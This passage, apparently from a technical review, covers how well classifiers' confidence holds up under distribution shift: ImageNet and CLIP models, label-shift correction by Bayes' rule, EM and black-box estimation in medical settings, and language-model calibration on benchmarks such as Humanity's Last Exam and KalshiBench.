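They then trained one network with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the best amount depended on how corrupted the test images were. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Comparing models after temperature scaling on clean data is therefore a better test of how they respond to shift, even if the unscaled model is better to use.

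Hekler and colleagues didn't test why the newer models are underconfident. These models are typically trained with heavy augmentation and regularization, and some of these techniques, including CutMix and label smoothing, are known to lower confidence. Architecture and pretraining could also contribute.

### Medical and satellite images

The pattern changed when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the models on breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays, retinal scans and images of skin lesions. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four datasets. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolution suits the fine local textures that matter in these images, but did not test this explanation.

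Hekler and colleagues also applied 15 kinds of corruption to the skin images. This time ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE, and BEiT's rose the least. They conclude that the newer models' robustness on ImageNet came from their training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar images, and not from their architecture. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have removed the underconfidence that had masked the effect of corruption. ECE alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

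Pretraining on images similar to those in the task doesn't guarantee better calibration under shift. *Beyond Accuracy* found that, on satellite tasks, encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had a higher average ECE than general-purpose ones for all three types of corruption at all five severities. One possible reason is that general-purpose pretraining often includes blurred and recolored images, while satellite pretraining relies mostly on cropping, flipping and masking. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the study can't isolate the cause.

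No encoder was best in every condition. Under medium cloud, a small Swin transformer had the lowest ECE, at 9%, while nearly all the others were above 20%. Under motion blur, the same Swin was only average at 9%, and a large ViT did better at 4%.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns from images paired with captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption match. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task's labeled images.

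Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested this more widely, with 84 zero-shot and 44 fine-tuned CLIP models and 127 other ImageNet models. Calibration varied with the source and amount of training data. Models trained on one collection of 80 million web images were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. The earlier favorable results came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's data.

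Tu and colleagues then fitted a temperature on half of ImageNet's ordinary validation images. Afterward, the zero-shot models were better calibrated than the other groups on both ordinary and shifted images. On ImageNet-A, temperature scaling lowered ECE for the CLIP models but not for the others.

This is the opposite of what happened to EVA and ConvNeXt under severe shift. A likely explanation is that the scale of a zero-shot model's raw confidence comes from matching images with captions and is not tuned to the task. The confidence may therefore be wrong in the same direction on ordinary and shifted images, in which case one temperature can correct both. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which the raw similarities from CLIP and a related model, SigLIP, give almost equal probabilities to all classes.

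Adapting CLIP to a task can undo its good calibration. In Tu and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set. Other methods adapt the model to unlabeled images during use. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) tests such methods on four shifted ImageNet sets and reports the lowest ECE after a correction that moves the average entropy of the predictions back toward its level before adaptation.

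Even without adaptation, CLIP's calibration varies with the subject of the images. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP has an ECE of 1.6% on everyday objects and 9.1% on satellite images, with an average of 4.4% over ten datasets.

### Has scale solved the problem or moved it?

Corrupted photographs are a limited test of large models, partly because web-scale training data already contain such images. A harder test keeps the picture sharp and changes what it shows. Su and colleagues trained networks to recognize broad categories, such as dogs, from some kinds and tested them on others. Their largest test had 383 familiar kinds and 3,872 unfamiliar ones in 25 categories. All these networks started from random weights:

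| Network | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Confidence, familiar | Confidence, unfamiliar | ECE, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 80.7% | 51.3% | 82.8% | 72.7% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0% | 60.7% | 93.4% | 82.3% | 21.7% |
| ViT | 84.1% | 50.1% | 92.5% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 91.3% | 61.3% | 95.4% | 86.7% | 25.4% |

A newer architecture alone did not improve calibration on unfamiliar kinds of images. AlexNet, from 2012, was better calibrated than ConvNeXt, and the ViT was the worst calibrated of all.

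Su and colleagues also corrupted the familiar images until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had lost on the unfamiliar kinds. Across four datasets, its confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points under corruption but only 9.9 points on the unfamiliar kinds. A benchmark of blurred and noisy images will therefore tend to understate the overconfidence caused by new content.

Pretraining the network on ImageNet's 1,000 detailed classes reduced the rise in ECE between familiar and unfamiliar kinds from 19.2 points to 12.8. Accuracy dropped about as much as without pretraining, but confidence dropped more. The pretrained features also made unfamiliar kinds easier to detect by their distance from the training data, raising AUROC from 0.45 to 0.75. Pretraining on detailed classes may have taught the network differences within each category that it didn't need to learn to predict the 25 broad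 labels.

When Su and colleagues raised the number of kinds of object per category from one to four and kept the number of images fixed, the rise in ECE shrank from 31 points to 23. This benefit from variety may help explain why simply enlarging the pretraining collection did little for BiT. Its calibration was measured on ordinary photographs, where covering more kinds of object helps less.

The evidence suggests that large-scale pretraining has reduced overconfidence under many shifts, including the real ones on which Roschewitz and colleagues found fine-tuned foundation models better calibrated than networks trained from scratch. The remaining overconfidence is most visible where the images or their content are less familiar. But distance from the pretraining data can't fully explain this, since the satellite encoders did worse on satellite images.

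Su and colleagues' pretraining test used only ImageNet, so it doesn't show how a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images would handle kinds of object it has never seen.

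## Recalibration when class frequencies change

Label shift, as in the epidemic example from the first section, changes the class frequencies but not what the inputs in each class look like, unlike blur, clouds or unfamiliar breeds of dog. The resulting errors in the model's probabilities are predictable, and a short formula corrects them.

Users can apply the formula without new labels because label shift with K classes leaves only K − 1 frequencies unknown, and these can be estimated from unlabeled inputs. For example, when a disease becomes more common, more scans look like those of sick patients. Reweighting for covariate shift requires an estimate of how common every kind of input has become, which is hard for images.

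### Correcting the probabilities with Bayes' rule

For a calibrated model, Bayes' rule gives the probability of class y on input x before and after the shift:

p_old(y | x) = p(x | y) · p_old(y) / p_old(x)

p_new(y | x) = p(x | y) · p_new(y) / p_new(x)

Label shift means that p(x | y), the chance that a member of class y produces input x, is the same in both lines. Dividing the second line by the first removes it:

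p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · [p_new(y) / p_old(y)] · [p_old(x) / p_new(x)]

The last factor is the same for every class, so the correction is to multiply each class probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, and then divide the results by their sum so that they add up to one.

Suppose a disease model is trained on data with 50% prevalence and used in a clinic where prevalence is 5%. The ratio of clinic frequency to training frequency is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for disease and 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for no disease. If the model gives a patient a 0.80 chance of disease, multiplying each class's probability by its ratio gives 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.20 × 1.9 = 0.38. The corrected chance of disease is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.38), or about 0.17. A predicted chance of 0.50 becomes 0.05, and only patients with a predicted chance above 0.95 are still more likely to be sick than healthy.

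With two classes, the correction adds the same constant, here −2.9, to every patient's logit gap. This doesn't change the ranking of patients, so AUROC stays the same. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a probability of 0.50 unchanged at any temperature.

### Estimating the new frequencies by expectation-maximization

A hospital may know its disease prevalence from its records. If it doesn't, it can use the method of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. This applies expectation-maximization (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some data are missing, which here are the new labels:

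1. Start with the old class frequencies.
2. Correct the probabilities of every new case with the formula above, using the current frequencies.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all new cases. These averages are the new estimate of the frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the disease model has only two outputs, 0.82 for patients it flags and 0.11 for everyone else. These outputs are calibrated at 50% prevalence if the model flags 90% of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of healthy ones (its specificity). In the clinic, it flags 23.5% of patients, and its average prediction is 0.28. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 28% lowers the average to 0.18. Repeating the correction, with each new average as the prevalence estimate, lowers it to 0.14, then 0.11, until it settles at 0.05.

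Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on three medical datasets with equal numbers of each class, then tested them on data where one class made up 20% of cases. EM estimated that share at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders. Correcting the outputs raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% on diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% on liver disorders, close to the accuracy expected from correcting with the true frequencies. On breast cancer, accuracy rose by less than a percentage point. These results don't measure how well the corrected probabilities were calibrated.

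The correction can make predictions slightly worse when class frequencies haven't changed, because the estimated frequencies are never exact. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether the estimated frequencies fit the data significantly better than the old ones, and correcting only if they do.

### Black-box shift estimation

The second method uses only the model's error rates and the share of cases it flags. If π is the new prevalence, then

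share flagged = sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)

0.235 = 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.05. With more classes there is one such equation per predicted class. The error rates come from a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model assigns members of each class to every class on labeled data from before the shift.

Epidemiologists in the 1960s used confusion matrices to correct estimates of class frequencies. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) developed this idea for modern classifiers as black-box shift estimation. The estimate provably converges to the true class frequencies if the shift is pure label shift, every class in the new data also occurs in the training data, and the confusion matrix is invertible, so that the equations have a single solution. The model doesn't have to be calibrated or even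 accurate.

A weak model makes the estimate noisier. In the two-class case, solving for π means dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. An error of one percentage point in the share flagged then shifts the estimate by about 1.4 points. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, the same error would shift the estimate by 10 points.

### Why expectation-maximization needs a calibrated model

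Suppose an overconfident version of the disease model flags the same patients but outputs 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.82 and 0.11. Black-box estimation uses only the flags, so it still estimates a prevalence of 5%, while EM estimates 21%. At 50% prevalence, outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 imply that the model flags only 5% of healthy patients, so EM attributes most of the flags to disease.

Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, tested whether recalibrating the model first would fix this. They compared temperature scaling with a version that also adds a fitted constant to each class's logit:

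pₖ ∝ exp(zₖ/T + bₖ)

The constants bₖ can correct a model that overestimates one class on average, which a temperature alone can't. The table gives the median squared error of the estimated frequency ratios (lower is better). The image datasets had the most extreme shift tested, and the share of healthy eyes in the retinal scans went from 73% to 90%.

| Method | Recalibration | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Retinal scans |
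|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | None | 0.0080 | 1.72 | 0.057 |
| EM | Temperature | 0.0069 | 0.30 | 0.053 |
| EM | Temperature and class constants | 0.0002 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Black-box | None | 0.0009 | 0.44 | 0.026 |
| Black-box | Temperature and class constants | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

The black-box rows use average probabilities instead of counts of predicted classes. EM was the worse method on all three datasets without recalibration, but the best when recalibrated with class constants. However, a regularized form of black-box estimation did slightly better under the mildest shift on CIFAR-100 with the largest sample.

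Alexandari and colleagues also found that EM can lower accuracy when the old frequencies are taken from the old labels. If the model's average prediction differs from the share of each class among those labels, EM will estimate a shift even in unchanged data. On retinal scans with half the eyes healthy, EM after temperature scaling lowered accuracy by 65 points when the old frequencies came from the labels, but raised it by 2.7 points when they came from the model's average predictions. The choice made no difference when the calibration included class constants.

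*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) explains why the two methods are related. It proves that with enough data EM finds the true frequencies if the model is fully calibrated and its soft confusion matrix, built from probabilities instead of predicted classes, is invertible. Calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough. The paper also shows that using a confusion matrix is a crude form of recalibration, because it gives every flagged patient the same probability, the share of flagged patients who were sick in the old data. That share is 0.82 in the example, which is why EM and black-box estimation both arrived at 5%.

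This crude recalibration discards information because it treats a patient with a predicted probability of 0.99 the same as one at 0.55. In Garg and colleagues' experiments, the squared error of EM was as little as a tenth that of black-box estimation. The advantage disappeared when they gave EM only the confusion-matrix probabilities.

### Changing prevalence in medicine

In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested the correction on 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays, endoscopy and microscopy. They calibrated the networks on existing development data and tested them on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, even after temperature scaling. When they instead reweighted the calibration data to the new frequencies and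 fitted a temperature and a constant for each class, the calibration error stayed close to zero, even if the assumed frequencies were slightly wrong. On the two-class tasks, the error rate was on average 25% lower than without recalibration.

Few researchers take this step. Among 53 papers that used the same datasets, Godau and colleagues found only one that mentioned recalibration.

In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 74% of the development cases were benign, compared with 52% of the test cases. Correcting for this difference lowered ECE overall and for malignant cases.

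The class frequencies implied by a model's predictions can also differ from those in its training data. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) applied a published heart-disease model to 45,878 patients at a new hospital. The model's average predicted chance of aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, was 40%, but 5% of patients had it. Across 11 conditions, predictions were too high by an average of 29 percentage points.

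The model's predicted probabilities were already 27 points too high on its original test data, so the new hospital was not the main cause of the overestimates. Otabor and colleagues largely fixed the problem by treating the outputs as if each condition had affected half of the training patients, then correcting them to the published training prevalence. This required no outcome data from the new hospital. The correction adds a constant to every logit, so it can't fix logits that are too spread out, as they were for one leaking-valve condition.

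Godau and colleagues only resampled existing images, so label shift held by construction in their tests. Datasets collected in different countries are a harder test. Lu, Li and Evans (2025), in *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, trained simple statistical models on blood counts and age from five studies. The share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% to 61% across these studies. Correcting for prevalence improved calibration in 20 of 28 pairs of training and test data.

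The datasets clearly differed in more than their class frequencies. Label shift alone does not affect AUROC, but the models' AUROC fell from at least 0.74 on their own data to as low as 0.55 on new datasets. Age differences were part of the reason, since some datasets contained only children and one contained only adults.

Several kinds of change can also build up in one hospital. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes seven models of acute kidney injury followed for nine years. They continued to rank patients equally well but lost calibration because both the injury rate and its relation to the predictors changed. A prevalence correction addresses only the change in injury rate.

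Developers are nevertheless building the correction into clinical tools. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which estimates whether an infection will resist antibiotics, lets a hospital enter its local resistance rate and adjusts each prediction accordingly.

### Frequencies that drift

Both estimation methods assume that class frequencies are constant within a batch of new cases. If prevalence changes every week, the user has to choose how far back the batch should go. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer window makes the estimate less noisy but more out of date.

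Suppose the clinic sees 100 patients a week and prevalence rises by half a percentage point a week. With one week of data, the black-box estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to be useful when prevalence is near 5%. Ten weeks of data cut the standard error to about 2 points, but the average case is then more than four weeks old, so the estimate also lags current prevalence by about 2 points.

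*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that most methods still require a batch. One alternative is to update the estimate with every case, which in its simplest form means

new estimate = (1 − γ) · old estimate + γ · corrected probability for the latest case

With γ = 0.001, the estimate depends mostly on the last thousand or so cases, so choosing γ involves the same trade-off as choosing a window length. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) combines an online form of EM with a prior over the class frequencies. The prior can steady the estimate when there are few cases.

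Methods that continuously update their estimates of class frequencies assume that the appearance of each class stays fixed. If a scanner slowly deteriorates, they will treat the resulting change in its images as a change in prevalence.

### When the correction makes probabilities worse

Suppose prevalence stays at 50%, but a new scanner makes the disease look fainter, so the model's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The model now flags 40% of patients instead of 55%, and both methods estimate that prevalence has dropped to 29%.

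| | Flagged patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of disease | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Model's probability | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| After correction to 29% | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The correction moves both probabilities down, and both end up further from the truth than before. ECE rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

Something similar could happen with the model in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. On images from a new collection, it graded 86% of eyes as healthy, and its agreement with the reference grades fell from 0.87 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It also ranked eyes by severity less accurately, so the change in class frequencies was not the only cause. Adjusting its cut-offs with labels from the new collection raised agreement only to 0.58.

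A class that wasn't in the training data can also distort the estimate. If 10% of patients at the clinic with 5% prevalence have a different illness that the model never saw in training, and the model flags 60% of them, the estimated prevalence of the original disease rises from 5% to 11%.

Even when only prevalence changes, it may change by different amounts in different groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that the calibration gap then differs between groups, so a single correction for the whole population can't remove it in every group.

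### What unlabeled data can reveal

Under label shift, the old inputs should look like the new ones once each class in the old data is reweighted by its estimated frequency ratio. Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing the two sets with a statistical test. A difference larger than sampling error means something other than the class frequencies has changed.

The share of flagged patients alone can't provide this check, because with one equation and one unknown, almost any share fits some prevalence. It reveals a problem only when the implied prevalence is impossible. If the disease model flagged only 15% of patients, the estimated prevalence would be −7%, a clear sign that its error rates had changed or that the sample was too small. The full distribution of the model's probabilities, or of its internal features, gives many more equations and so a stronger test.

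If the test fails, a weaker assumption may still hold. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses whose frequencies can change. This could cover a disease whose mild form has become more common, as long as the training data included the mild form.

Some failures cannot be detected from unlabeled data. In the scanner example, suppose the new scanner makes 43% of sick patients indistinguishable from healthy ones and leaves the others unchanged. Sensitivity then falls to 0.6. The scans have exactly the same distribution as they would if prevalence had dropped to 29%, so no test on the scans alone can distinguish the two cases, however many scans there are.

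A class missing from a new dataset's labels can be just as hard to detect. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined a new dataset whose labeling standard could not represent one of the classes. The estimation and detection procedures tested in the paper did not reveal the mismatch, so researchers had to learn about it from the dataset's documentation.

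In the scanner case, labels for 100 randomly chosen patients can distinguish a prevalence of 50% from one of 29%, because the share who are sick has a standard error of about 5 points. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) estimates prevalence from a labeled pilot sample, then adds the same constant to every logit so that the average prediction equals that estimate.

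In the scanner example, that adjustment would give 0.91 for flagged patients and 0.22 for the rest. The average prediction would be right and ECE would fall to 0.13, but the predicted chance of disease would still be 16 points too high for flagged patients and 11 points too low for the others. Removing those errors requires enough labels to estimate the disease rate in each group separately.

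## Language model confidence on unfamiliar questions

Language models answer questions on almost any subject, and users seldom know whether the training data covered it. The confidence that models state is usually far too high on hard questions and often too low on easy ones. Training a model to predict its own accuracy helps considerably. But on subjects far from the training questions, the prediction mostly reflects how strongly the model favors one answer, and models favor some wrong answers as strongly as right ones.

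### Four ways to read confidence

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and divide each by their sum. If C gets 0.40 and the other letters get 0.10 each, the model's confidence in C is 0.40/0.70, or 0.57.

Token probabilities are harder to use on open-ended questions, because a model can word the same answer in many ways. They are also misleading when the model reasons in writing before it answers. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once the model has named C as the answer in its reasoning, the next token will almost certainly be C, however weak the reasoning was.

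A simpler way to estimate confidence is to ask the model for a percentage. This works even when a company hides the token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text and depends on the wording of the request. Models also tend to round their percentages, as people do. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, 91% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five. For the three models where they could compare the two methods, stated percentages were usually slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

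A third way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. The last is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right. It requires access to those activations and a set of questions with known answers.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions, comparing stated confidence with agreement between an answer and three further answers. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for the two models, against 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. All three further answers repeated the same mistake in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

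These scores are imprecise because there were so few errors. Stated confidence also depended somewhat on how the question was worded. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again in equivalent words, stated confidence crossed a threshold of 0.8 for between 4% and 9% of them.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An image classifier trained on photographs from three hospitals is out of distribution at a fourth. A model trained on much of the web has no such clear boundary, so researchers test three kinds of unfamiliarity:

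- New domain: the questions come from a subject that was absent from the data used to train or calibrate the confidence estimate, such as medicine after arithmetic.
- Greater difficulty: the subject is familiar, but the questions demand more knowledge or longer reasoning than most training examples.
- Later events: the answer depends on something that happened after the training cutoff, the date when the training data ends.

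Only events that happened after a language model's training data was collected are certain to be missing from it. The data may include an obscure web page that answers a hard question, and it may cover a subject thoroughly even if the confidence estimate was fitted without questions on that subject.

### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger models' token probabilities were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. The researchers also showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and read the probability of the token for "true". This gave useful confidence estimates on open-ended questions too.

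"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" (Kadavath et al., 2022) describes models trained to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. On new tasks, the predictions still helped separate questions the models could answer from those they couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that later training can also harm calibration. On part of a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

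Pretraining minimizes negative log-likelihood on the next token, which is a proper scoring rule and therefore rewards accurate probabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead rewards answers that people prefer, so the model can earn more reward by concentrating its probability on one popular answer, even if that answer is right only 70% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the resulting miscalibration in their own models on the tests they tried, which means the models had retained much of their information about uncertainty.

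### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, the best-known test of confidence on hard questions, has 2,500 expert-level questions, 41% of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. For each question, a model gives an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark uses the root mean square calibration error used earlier for AugMix and PixMix.

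| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

Accuracy and calibration on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* have both improved. On November 24, 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39%. Entries with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. The next two entries had accuracies of 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%, respectively.

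A language model's accuracy limits how overconfident it can be, as it does for image classifiers. On a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam, released in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 is right 80% of the time, so it can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average. As models become more accurate, their calibration error on the exam will tend to fall even if their stated confidence stays the same.

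A model can also have a low error when its stated confidence carries little information. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) investigated why OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34% when the older o1 had 83%. They replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
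|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |

The o1 model was nearly certain of almost everything. The o3 model spread its confidence percentages evenly over the whole range, which lowered its error, but it did not do significantly better than random numbers. Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between accuracy and confidence when they plotted them.

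By the same reasoning, a model with 46.5% accuracy that stated random confidences would have a calibration error of roughly 25% to 30%, somewhat worse than the leaderboard's 20%. But a model that stated 46% confidence for every answer would have an error near zero. The exam's results would be much more informative if they included AUROC.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Calibration error therefore doesn't measure how often a model fabricates answers, though people commonly read it that way.

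### Questions chosen because models failed

The exam's questions were deliberately hard for the models of the time. Contributors tested each question on several leading models, and the organizers rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that the low accuracy results partly from this design.

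Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly makes even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and 800 of them are right. On the 200 questions left after filtering, the model's confidence is 80% and its accuracy is zero.

The objection is decisive for the models used to filter the questions but weaker for later models, which it affects only where they make the same mistakes. GPT-5 was not available when the organizers chose the questions, yet its error was 50%. A good confidence estimate should also be lower when a question looks difficult. Still, people with hard questions don't choose them because similar models got them wrong, so the exam probably overstates the overconfidence they will encounter.

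Some of the questions were also faulty. FutureHouse, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*, confirming 668 questions, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The calibration errors below, in percent, are for text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer the team changed.

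| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 36 | 63 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 32 | 59 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56 | 46 | 70 | 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 73 | 63 | 83 | 47 |

Correcting the exam reduced the error of each of these models by about 8 to 10 points, so faulty questions explain less than a quarter of the apparent overconfidence.

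If the official answer to a changed question was originally wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, so an easier question could pass the filter. After Zhai and colleagues corrected these questions, GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with 43% on the whole revised exam. The last column may therefore be the exam's fairest estimate, because the filter distorted it least. The errors in that column are still large, and they may be slightly too low because models helped to propose and check the corrections, which could favor the answers that models tend to give.

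### The hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues used tests that nobody had filtered in this way. They registered their analysis plan in advance and put six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Mean confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. That average hides large errors in both directions, as these results for two of the models show:

| Test | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | o3 accuracy | o3 confidence |
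|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems from a law school exam | 36% | 86% | 97% | 82% |
| True-or-false trivia | 85% | 93% | 86% | 83% |
| School science | 97% | 92% | 98% | 83% |
| Reading comprehension | 93% | 79% | 98% | 76% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the logic problems, where it was usually wrong, than on reading comprehension, where it was nearly always right. The same logic problems were easy for o3, which was underconfident on them. How hard a test is therefore depends on the model. The logic results come from only 86 questions, because the team kept those that every model answered in a usable form.

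Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. Comparing tests can't isolate the cause, because the tests also differ in subject and format. Michael and colleagues also note that they made this comparison after seeing the results.

LifeEval is a test in which only the difficulty of the questions changes. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess.

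For guesses within one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, when the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability therefore rose by 82 points, while confidence rose by only 46, a little more than half as much. The pattern is similar in image classifiers whose confidence falls more slowly than their accuracy when images are corrupted.

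On LifeEval, stated confidence correlated much more strongly with the true probability for models that reason at length before answering (0.94) than for the chat models (0.48). Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, stated about 80% confidence regardless of difficulty.

Part of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memorized data. An automated check found strong signs of the actual life table figures in 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that was nearly as well calibrated. Dropping every answer with such signs also did not remove the hard-easy effect.

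Hard questions don't always make models overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions whose answers are unknowable, so the models can only guess. They mostly stated 25% confidence, the test's minimum, meant for "I don't know", but were right far more often than that. Across the whole test, five of the 15 models had a worse Brier score than someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%. The best two models scored about as well as the single human tester.

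### Events after the training cutoff

Questions about events after a model's training cutoff avoid two weaknesses of the exam. Nobody can select them based on which ones the model got wrong, and its training text doesn't contain the outcomes. *KalshiBench* (2025) uses 300 questions from Kalshi, a US market where people bet on future events, all settled after the training cutoffs of the five models it tested.

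All five models were overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.120. GPT-5.2 with its most extensive reasoning was about as accurate but had an ECE of 0.395. Only one of the five had a better Brier score than a forecaster who assigns every question a probability equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes.

The test is so small that if the questions were spread evenly over ten confidence bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. Chance could therefore explain part of the best result's error, but not an ECE of 0.395. The reasoning that helped on LifeEval evidently didn't help here, plausibly because a long argument for one outcome raises confidence without adding evidence about an event that is still undecided. Forecasts of laboratory results would carry the same risk.

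### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, so an obvious remedy is to train it directly. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) did this with ten fairly small models and examined what the models had learned.

Yax and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without written reasoning. They defined a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a copy of the model, with a LoRA correction and a linear probe, to predict this probability before answering. They kept whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, out of training and tested the copy on those.

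Before training, the models' stated confidence percentages had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the probe's confidence estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the held-out topics. This comparison mixes confidence stated in text with confidence measured by a probe, but the improvement occurred for every model and dataset.

So training transfers to new topics, at least within the same dataset. To find out what the probe had picked up, the researchers also measured the consistency of each model's answers:

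consistency = 1 − H / log M

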